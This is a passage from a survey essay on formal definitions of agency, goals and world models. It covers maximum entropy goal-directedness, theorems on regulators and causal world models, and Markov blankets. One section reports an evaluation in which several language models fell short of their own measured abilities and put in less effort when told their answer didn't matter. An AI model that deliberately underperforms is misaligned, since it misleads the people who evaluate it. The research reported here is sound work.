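Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising, and probably arises because MEG matches policies by expected utility. An agent that occasionally steps off a cliff loses a lot of reward, so the maximum entropy policy with the same reward is much more erratic than the agent and predicts its behaviour badly. A different utility function can fit the agent's usual route better.

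The second experiment uses optimal policies and makes the task easier by extending the goal to more squares:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score rises slightly at four squares, against this trend. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a slightly worse explanation than the true reward, so the lower bound can fall short in practice.

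### What a score leaves open

Calculating MEG does not require a causal graph, but it requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. It may also take too much computation for large problems, unlike CliffWorld, which has only 40 squares. The result also depends on which variables one measures.

A more basic limit is that MEG covers only the situations a system encounters. If two policies differ only in their first move, but that move takes them to different parts of the environment, their scores can differ by any amount. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even an observer who knows a system's goal cannot always predict its behaviour in new situations.

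Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system has exact estimates of each treatment's effects on its current patients. Suppose it is then used for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two causal models fit all the system's data but recommend opposite treatments for these patients. By the system's own estimate, the second treatment could be 0.4 worse than the first or 0.8 better, on a scale where outcomes range from 0 to 1. They also give an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out a decision, which is easier to satisfy if the new blood pressure was already common among the earlier patients.

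*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) considers a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. All its policies are equally good, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero. In a similar example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. A score of zero is defensible if MEG measures evidence that a system brings something about. But the first mouse may well be searching because it wrongly expects to find cheese, and MEG cannot represent that expectation.

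Another objection is that goals are rarely specific enough to measure. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later. Each added detail defines a slightly different goal, and no general method determines which one the mouse has. Adding a second mouse makes measurement harder, because each may need to predict what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

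Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well a model fits a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett would probably accept the first claim but reject the second, since he holds that how well a method of prediction works is an objective fact. Choosing between similar goals remains a problem on either view.

### Counting the goals a policy would serve

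Xu and Rivera take a different approach, in which a policy is goal-directed if it would be nearly optimal for many reward functions. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

1. Choose a policy uniformly at random.
2. Choose a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it.
3. Do the same, but with a sparse reward function, which is close to zero in most situations.

A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under one of the later methods divided by its probability under an earlier one. Sparse rewards are a simple substitute for simple goals because they take fewer numbers to specify. They also favour policies that plan ahead, because the rewards are often several steps away.

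Calculating these probabilities directly would be impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier. They generate half the policies by one method and half by the other, and the classifier learns to estimate the probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is p/(1 − p). A policy that the classifier rates as equally likely to have come from either method has p = 0.5 and a score of 1, while p = 0.9 gives a score of 9.

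Unlike MEG, Xu and Rivera's measure gives higher scores to policies that serve more goals, though an agent with one fixed purpose may not need that generality. A policy that is the only optimal one for a single unusual goal gets the maximum MEG for that goal, but it would score low on Xu and Rivera's measure because it serves so few others.

The first test of the classifier used 10,000 small decision processes, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stays in the same state forever, followed by how many other states it can reach directly from the states it visits. Policies that kept more states within reach were more likely to be optimal for some reward. The classifier could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones, and it did worse when the transitions between states were less structured.

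For language models, they replaced rewards with training signals. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, on mathematics problems, with feedback either on every token (a word or part of a word) or on one random token per text. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their internal activations. It also worked on models trained on a different set of problems, where it correctly placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the other two groups. The training method therefore leaves a recognisable trace, but it is much less clear that the trace is goal-directedness, since feedback on one token is only loosely similar to a distant reward.

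Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of looking for goals inside a model, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not identify a network's task from its weights. But the classifiers used raw weights, not activations, so this does not directly contradict the result for language models.

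### Effort and ability in language models

A low score on most of these measures can mean that a system is not pursuing a goal or that it is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They fix the goal in advance by stating it in the prompt, which also rules out trivial utility functions. Their formula is

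GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result),

where each result is an average. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model achieves 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A weak model that does its best scores 1 even if its tower is far from the tallest possible. A score above 1 means that the experimenters underestimated its abilities.

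To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues divide each task into subtasks and test the model on these separately. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. One subtask is simply to estimate the height of a block. A simulation then takes the errors the model made there, adds them to the true heights, picks the two blocks that appear tallest, and records the height of the resulting tower. The four main tasks are:

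- building the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height,
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible,
- building those two towers despite random disturbances and distracting text,
- doing all of this with blocks of unknown height.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 repetitions of each setting. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers.

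Longer conversations can also make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues guided the Gemini models through all the subtasks in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, which means length does not fully explain the shortfall.

The score was also distinct from success at the task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was all they had to do, but no better than the other models on the task that combined planning and building, which lowered their scores. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks, and the ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling over. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when told that its answer didn't matter and better when told to "really go for it", though still well short of what it could do.

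These results assume that a model tries at least as hard on a short subtask as on a long task, and that it knows how to combine the subtasks. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, so a model that takes few measurements could be pursuing that goal rather than pursuing the stated one weakly. Everitt and colleagues accept that their score covers only the goal in the prompt. The models are now well over a year old, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current systems.

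*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a less formal test from the same year, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law and philosophical texts about intent. The part on purpose grades systems by level. A system that merely reacts is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily diverted is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context or over a short period is at level 2. Such levels are easier to use in regulation than a number like 0.19, but they depend more on the judgement of whoever assigns them.

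### Mistaken beliefs and missing goals

A system can also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly, as the mouse in the empty grid does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for such mistakes by examining a model's activations as well as its actions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like.

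The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model also picked up keys that served no purpose. With no door in the grid, it still did so in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. A useless key could therefore look like a second goal on a purely behavioural measure.

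The model's representation of its surroundings was estimated by training a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one, so by this measure these moves were sensible given the model's inaccurate representation of the grid.

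This figure may be too high, because several moves are often equally good and some would match a faulty map by chance. Over all moves, the model's actions also agreed slightly less well with the reconstructed map than with the real grid, perhaps because the reconstruction is imprecise. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choices only by altering the activations in every layer at once, and then only at certain positions in the text. They have therefore not shown that the model uses the reconstructed map to decide where to go.

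## Beliefs and world models as part of the definition

Arghal and colleagues could look for a map in a language model's activations because they already knew what the map should show. Some definitions of agency start with a more basic condition, which a physical system must meet before anyone can treat its internal states as beliefs.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, propose such a condition. They describe a system as a machine with internal states, inputs, and a rule (possibly random) that gives the next state from the current state and the input. To interpret the machine, an observer adds two things:

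- a model of a hidden world, which gives the probabilities of the next hidden state and the next input for each current hidden state,
- an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each internal state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hidden states h. This distribution is the belief that the observer attributes to the machine in state y.

The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state match Bayes' rule. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s, and can then move to state y′. Let P_y be the probabilities that follow from the model and the belief at y. The condition is

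P_y(h′, s) = P_y(s) · ψ(h′ | y′)

for every next hidden state h′ and every transition the machine can make. Dividing by P_y(s) gives the usual formula for a posterior belief. If P_y(s) is zero, the input was impossible according to the machine's beliefs, and the condition allows it to move to any state. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

The condition concerns only the machine's internal workings, so its beliefs can be consistent but false. In one example, a machine records how many more +1 inputs than −1 inputs it has received. We can interpret it as deciding between two hypotheses about a biased coin, that +1 comes up 75% of the time or that −1 does. Starting from even odds, a lead of k for +1 makes the odds 3^k to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, so a lead of two means a belief of 0.9 in it. This interpretation remains consistent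 even if the coin is fair.

### A thermostat with two states

Take a thermostat that remembers only its latest reading. It has two internal states, "cold" and "warm", and always moves to the one that matches the new reading. Let the hidden world be the actual temperature of the room, also cold or warm. The table tries five models of the room and the sensor:

| How the room changes | Sensor is right | Belief that the room is cold after a cold reading | Consistent? |
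|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same with probability 0.9 | always | 1 | yes |
| Stays the same with probability 0.6 | always | 1 | yes |
| Never changes | always | 1 | yes |
| Cold or warm with equal probability at each step | 80% of the time | 0.8 | yes |
| Stays the same with probability 0.9 | 80% of the time | depends on earlier readings | no |

In the fourth model, the probability that the room is cold and the sensor reports it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A cold reading has probability 0.5, so the posterior is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, whatever the thermostat's previous state was. In the third model, a reading that contradicts the previous one is impossible according to the thermostat's beliefs, so the condition doesn't restrict what happens next.

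The last model fails because it requires more memory than the thermostat has. Suppose the "cold" state represents a belief of 0.8 that the room is cold, and the "warm" state a belief of 0.2. From the "cold" state, the predicted probability of a cold room is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a cold reading raises it to 0.92. From the "warm" state, the prediction is 0.26, and the same reading raises it to only 0.58. The thermostat ends up in the "cold" state both times, but that state can represent only one belief. Assigning different beliefs to the two states doesn't help, because under this model the updated belief always depends on earlier readings.

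The definition is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose the thermostat stores the wrong reading 1% of the time. Either state can now follow any state and any reading, so the condition requires both states to represent the same posterior, and the thermostat's state no longer carries any belief about the room. Virgo and colleagues prove this for every finite machine in which all transitions are possible. An error rate of one in a billion has the same effect as 1%, because the condition depends only on which transitions are possible. This is a serious drawback because no physical memory is perfectly reliable. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but their definition requires exact updating.

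### Adding a goal

A machine that only updates its beliefs is a reasoner and not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and a goal. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives sensor values but cannot see the state directly. The standard solution combines a belief about the hidden state, updated by Bayes' rule, with an optimal policy π* that gives an action for each belief.

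A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation map whose model includes the effects of its outputs, and if its output ω(m) in every state m is the best action for the belief it has there:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The machine never receives the POMDP's rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

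To apply this to the thermostat, let it turn the heater on in its "cold" state and off in its "warm" state. Assume that the sensor is always right, that a warm room is worth 1 per step, that heating costs 0.2, and that each step counts half as much as the one before. The model gives these probabilities that the room will be warm at the next step:

| Room now | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
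| Cold | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Warm | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the thermostat's policy, the room will be warm at the next step with probability 0.9 whether it is cold or warm now. A warm room is therefore worth 1.2 more than a cold one, with 1 from the warmth and 0.2 from not heating. In a cold room, heating raises the chance of warmth by 0.8, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.48, more than the 0.2 saved by not heating. In a warm room, it raises the chance by only 0.1, which is worth 0.06, less than the 0.2 saved. The policy is therefore optimal, so the thermostat and this POMDP form an agent whose goal is a warm room.

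The same thermostat also fits the opposite goal, in which a cold room is worth 1. The table's top row now gives the probabilities that a cold room stays cold, and its bottom row gives the probabilities that a warm room becomes cold. A cold room is now worth 0.8 more than a warm one. Running the heater gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 in a cold room but only 0.04 in a warm room, so the best policy is again to heat when it is cold. Under this interpretation, the thermostat wants a cold room and believes that the heater keeps it cold, and nothing inside the thermostat favours one interpretation over the other.

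Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo do not consider how a system came about. Under their definition, rewiring the heater to cool the room does not affect whether the thermostat counts as an agent, only which of the two attributed beliefs is true.

Biehl and Virgo's own, less trivial example uses a POMDP that Sondik solved in 1978 and a machine whose state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From m = 0.5, one input moves m to 0.648 and the other moves it to 0.12, which are the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives.

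### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

An observer often can't see a system's internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) therefore describes a system only by its policy, which specifies how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. The paper interprets this policy using a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that also emits a success signal. The system can't observe this signal, and its goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If its policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, an observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to it.

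Like a constant utility function, a teleo-environment in which success never happens makes every policy optimal. Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one would exclude such cases, but *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that all deterministic policies, and no others, meet this requirement.

One half of the proof shows that a random policy can't be uniquely optimal. Its chance of success is an average over the policies it mixes, so at least one of them does as well or better. The other half shows that any deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some environment. One such environment gives success with probability 3/4 at each step for as long as the system follows the policy exactly, and makes success impossible after the first deviation. Following the policy forever succeeds with probability 1, while first deviating at step two succeeds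 with probability 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16. Even a heater that is stuck on therefore has a goal that uniquely explains its behaviour, together with a "belief" that switching off once would make success impossible.

McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" for tests that try to recognise agents by their behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' test avoids it by giving complicated goals less weight, which relies on an assumption about which goals are plausible.

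The theory's rule for updating beliefs differs from ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the first step brings success with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, and otherwise leads to situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y. In X, action A brings another success, and in Y, action B brings the first. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the system is probably in X, where A succeeds. But a second success adds no value, so the best choice is B, which raises the total chance of success from 0.9 to 1. The system should act as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, although it has no evidence of this. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", and prove that beliefs updated this way remain a permissible attribution for an optimal policy. Ordinary updating also works if the observer chooses an equivalent environment in which success can occur only once.

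Limits on memory can break this pattern. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver has to leave a road at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Any fixed rule fails, while tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds with probability 1/4. The best policy is therefore random, and McGregor and colleagues find that no beliefs attributed to such a driver update by value-laden filtering.

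McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't capture Dennett's crucial point that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the explanation involves limits on what a system can compute. Their framework also can't distinguish beliefs that describe the same state of the world, such as that a jar holds seven biscuits and that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The problem of multiple interpretations is worse here than in classical decision theory. Theorems such as Savage's start from a person's preferences and yield beliefs and utilities that are unique up to simple transformations, whereas the teleo-environments that fit one policy can differ completely.

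### Regulators with trivial models

In a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, provided the regulator isn't unnecessarily complex. The paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, leaves out this condition. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers every good regulator, where having a model means only that an observer can interpret the regulator as having one.

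The regulator's goal is a set G of "good" combined states of the regulator and its environment, for example those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is good if some non-empty set R lies within G and the combined system never leaves R once it is there. When the regulator is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to R. These beliefs rule states out but don't assign probabilities. Because the system stays in R, the new belief always includes every environment state compatible with the old belief, the action and the sensor reading. Because R lies within G, the regulator always believes that its goal is met. The converse also holds, so regulating well is equivalent to having such beliefs.

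The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. The theorem assigns it one unchanging belief, that the world is in R, and Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and success that depends on those changes. Many robots and simulated creatures fall in between, performing tasks with no obvious model. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) proves a related result for control theory, but only for controllers that observe everything they control.

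An observer who applies the theorem has to choose the system's boundary, its goal and how it reaches that goal. Virgo and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce this dependence on the observer: consider every possible choice at once, score the choices numerically, or find biological reasons to prefer some of them, such as a system's need to keep existing.

### Agents that adapt to changed environments

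For sufficiently competent agents, a stronger result is available, in which the model has to be approximately true. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility, and make these assumptions:

1. The decision doesn't affect utility through the environment. Predicting or diagnosing something fits this assumption, but moving through a maze doesn't.
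2. The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
3. The environment's variables include all common causes, and the utility function is known.

The agent then faces interventions on the environment. An intervention changes the value of a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or reversing it. It can also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't practise under the new conditions.

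For almost all diagrams that satisfy the assumptions, an agent's optimal policies under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of utility. The exceptions are diagrams with coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely utility varies but not its average. If the agent is not optimal but its expected utility is always within δ of the maximum, its policies determine an approximate model. Every conditional probability in this model is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The approximate graph may omit weak influences.

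The proof finds the interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a mouse always reaches the square it chooses and gets a utility of 1 if the cheese is there. The cheese is on the right with probability q, which we don't know. We tell the mouse that we will move the cheese to the left with probability r and otherwise leave it alone. Going right now succeeds with probability (1 − r)q, so the mouse should go left instead when this probability falls below 1/2. If it switches at r = 4/9, then q = 1/(2 × 5/9) = 0.9.

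A mouse whose result is within δ of the best possible may switch too early or too late, but only while the two choices differ by at most δ. Our estimate of q is therefore off by at most δ times the estimate, or about 0.018 if δ is 0.02.

The same method reveals causes further upstream. Suppose one of two cooks puts out the cheese. We put each cook on duty in turn and repeat the experiment. If the mouse switches at 4/9 with one cook and at 1/6 with the other, the first puts the cheese on the right 90% of the time and the second 60%. The mouse's choices therefore reveal how the choice of cook affects where the cheese goes, even if the mouse can't see who is on duty when it decides.

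This therefore covers variables the agent doesn't observe, provided that the agent performs well under interventions on them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all patients have received a treatment with known effects on various diseases. To assess risks well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the diseases and symptoms are causally related.

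They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find optimal policies under any such intervention, for any utility function of the environment's variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionally small losses. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables, they recovered the graph and the probabilities from an agent's decisions and measured how the errors depended on the agent's permitted loss.

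The theorem's main weakness is that it requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to reveal part of the causal model. The result of Bellot and colleagues described earlier shows how much can remain unknown when we see an agent in only one environment. Richens and Everitt also expect the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they don't prove it.

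### Agents that reach distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that do affect their environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent faces many goals instead of interventions. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

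Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of every such probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To extract the estimate, we offer the agent a bet on its own future. The mouse on the ice reaches the square it chooses with probability p = 0.75. It can meet its goal either by starting with one action and then ending up on the right at most k times in N attempts to go right, or by starting with a different action and ending up there more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it considers more likely. If N is 100, a perfect mouse switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = 75 as we raise k, and k/N at the switch is our estimate of p.

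The error bound follows from how far a less competent agent can be from the right switching point. The agent chooses an outcome only if it is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the alternative. At the switching point k, "at most k" and "at least k" must therefore each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The number of successes has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), so by a standard inequality k must be within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean. Each attempt takes two steps of the goal and the opening action takes one, so N = (n − 1)/2. Dividing by N gives the bound. With δ = 0.1, the estimate for the mouse is within 0.046 of the true value after 100 attempts and within 0.0046 after 10,000.

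The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal concerns only the next step, the mouse needs to know only that choosing right is the best way to end up on the right. This is true whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, so the exact value of p can't be inferred from its choices. The paper proves that an optimal agent of this kind doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities.

Savage's theorem, which typically concerns one-step choices, derives beliefs and a utility function that together fit an agent's choices, but the beliefs may be wrong. Here the experimenter sets the goals, so only the beliefs are unknown, and they must be nearly right for the agent to succeed at goals that take many steps.

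The original theorem also doesn't cover partially observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to these environments, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for similar results about robust decisions under uncertainty.

### World models as a consequence of competence

Both theorems assume a competent agent and prove that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Neither shows that the agent has a separate internal model or consults one when it acts. A lookup table listing the right action for every intervention or goal would also satisfy the assumptions. The word "contain" in the later paper's title is correct in the sense that a model can be recovered from the policy.

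The theorems therefore support treating an accurate world model as a consequence of broad competence, but give little reason to include it in the definition of an agent. Requiring one would exclude many systems that act for the sake of what they expect. The mouse that searches an empty grid for cheese has a false model, and a short-sighted mouse may have almost none. An accurate model is not sufficient for agency either, since a weather simulation can be very accurate without choosing anything.

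A definition could instead require beliefs that may be false, as Biehl and Virgo's does. This fits the mouse in the empty grid, but the definition must then also exclude the interpretation that a thermostat wants a cold room. The two theorems exclude such interpretations by testing a system under many interventions or with many goals. These tests can't be applied to a thermostat, because nobody can give it a new goal and it has only one response to each reading.

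## Finding the boundary between an agent and its environment

To attribute beliefs to a thermostat, an observer first has to decide that the thermostat is one thing and the room another. The other definitions also start from a division that somebody has already made, such as the rows and columns of a Cartesian frame. Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality requires the boundary to come from the system itself, and several researchers have tried to find such a boundary in a process that nobody has divided in advance.

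### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without drawing a boundary between agent and environment. An optimising system, in Flint's sense, reliably moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies, but a satellite doesn't, because a push sends it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A building site also qualifies, since timber and bricks end up as a house from many starting arrangements, even if it rains for a week or a tool breaks. The system here includes the builders, their tools and the materials, and the definition doesn't require anyone to say which of these is the agent.

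This suits an embedded agent like Emmy, but Kenton and colleagues object to it. Flint treats the division between what optimises and what it works on as a matter of degree, fairly clear for builders and bricks but absent in a growing tree. Disturbing the system doesn't easily reveal the division, because no house appears whether we take away the builders or the bricks.

### Markov blankets

A more direct approach looks for the boundary in the probabilities. Let μ be the variables inside a system, η those outside it and b a third set. Then b is a Markov blanket if inside and outside are independent once b is known:

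P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) · P(η | b).

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 as an aid to calculation. In a causal graph, the smallest Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The other parents are included because a shared child is a collider, and knowing its value makes its parents statistically dependent. Once the values of all the nodes in the blanket are known, the rest of the graph doesn't help predict the node.

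The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role in the free energy principle, a theory meant to cover everything that keeps itself in existence. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) stipulate that a thing is anything with a Markov blanket. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence. In their picture of a bacterium, the cell membrane is sensory and the filaments beneath it are active.

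The principle then attributes beliefs to the inside. Let q_μ(η) be a probability distribution over external states that depends on the internal state, much like the interpretation maps of Virgo and colleagues. The free energy is

F = −log p(μ, b) + D( q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b) ).

The first term is large when the system is in a state improbable for it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attributed belief is from the correct posterior, and is zero only if the two agree. The claim is that if a system has a blanket and its probabilities have settled into a steady state, its internal and active states tend to move towards lower free energy. They therefore look as if they are improving a belief about the outside and acting to keep the system in its usual states.

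Conditional independence alone is too common to pick out agents. A row of five dominoes, each of which usually knocks over the next, can be modeled as a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₅, where Xᵢ records whether domino i falls. Once we know whether the third domino fell, the first two provide no further information about the last two, so X₃ is a blanket between them. X₂ and X₄ also each separate the variables before them from those after. If we instead treat the third domino as the inside of a system, its blanket consists of the second and fourth dominoes. In Friston's terms, the second is its sensory state and the fourth is its active state.

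Blankets are just as common in time, because, as Friston and colleagues note, the present separates the past from the future in any Markovian system. They also apply their scheme to a mercury thermometer, with air temperature as the external state, bulb temperature as the sensory state, mercury volume as the active state and column height as the internal state. They accept that one can describe the thermometer either as a physical device or as inferring the temperature. The principle therefore covers many things that hardly anyone would call agents, so something else must distinguish the agents.

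### Two conditions that come apart

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, find that different papers use the term "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first is that inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states. The second is the independence statement above, applied to the steady state. They prove that neither condition implies the other.

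One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each drifts back towards zero, receives random noise and responds to two of the others with strength −2/3. The external and internal variables both respond to the sensory and active ones. The sensory variable responds to the external and active ones, and the active variable responds to the sensory and internal ones. The condition on influence holds, yet their figures imply that the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active ones.

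In a commentary on *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022), Virgo, Rosas and Biehl explain why a system's inside and outside are usually not independent given its blanket, meaning its current sensory and active states. Suppose a friend gives you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. Your memory and the paper now match, although nothing you currently sense or do carries the number. Under mild assumptions, inside and outside are independent given the whole history of what the system has sensed and done. This is a serious problem for defining agents by independence given current states, since anything with a memory is likely to violate that condition. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* also distinguishes acyclic graphs, where blankets are easy to identify, from the loop of perception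 and action.

Friston and colleagues accept that neither condition implies the other, and that early versions of the principle didn't make this clear. They restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both conditions, and give a form of dynamics that guarantees both. This form requires extra independences, for instance between active and external states given the remaining states, and rules out certain circular flows across the boundary. The counterexamples don't have this form, so they don't refute the restricted principle. But the restriction weakens the claim that the principle applies to everything that persists, and Virgo, Rosas and Biehl doubt that living organisms satisfy the restriction.

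Biehl and colleagues' other main target is a 2013 lemma, according to which there is always a belief q_μ(η) that makes the internal and active states descend the free energy. They construct systems that satisfy both conditions but have no such belief that depends only on the internal state. Even where one exists, it need not be close to the correct posterior. The original proof shows at most that the slope of the divergence D is zero, and D can be constant without being small.

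Friston and colleagues reply that the size of D doesn't matter, because adding a constant to the free energy leaves its slopes unchanged. This is correct about motion, but a constant D can't justify describing the inside as having solved an inference problem. Suppose a thermometer's scale reads 10 degrees too high, and that the attributed belief and the correct posterior are both normal distributions with a standard deviation of one degree. D is then 50 at every reading. The mercury moves exactly as it would behind a correct scale, even though the mean of the attributed belief is always 10 standard deviations too high.

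Newer versions of the free energy principle assign the belief to the average or most likely internal state for each state of the Markov blanket. Friston and colleagues conclude that the inference appears only on average, and compare this to averaging a brain's responses over many trials. Biehl and colleagues object that this average depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why the inside should be said to encode the belief. The average would leave out information held only inside, such as a number someone has memorised.

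### Boundaries in a model and in the world

Bruineberg et al. raise a more philosophical objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets as a tool is no evidence that Friston blankets exist.

Their main example of this shift is a simulation Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a fluid under short-range forces, and a third of them can't exert electrochemical force on the others. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and found their blanket from a table of which particles affect which. The blanket particles surround the inside like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the forces are short-range. They add that the result depends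 on several choices, such as leaving the Newtonian forces out of the table and setting a threshold for when two particles count as connected.

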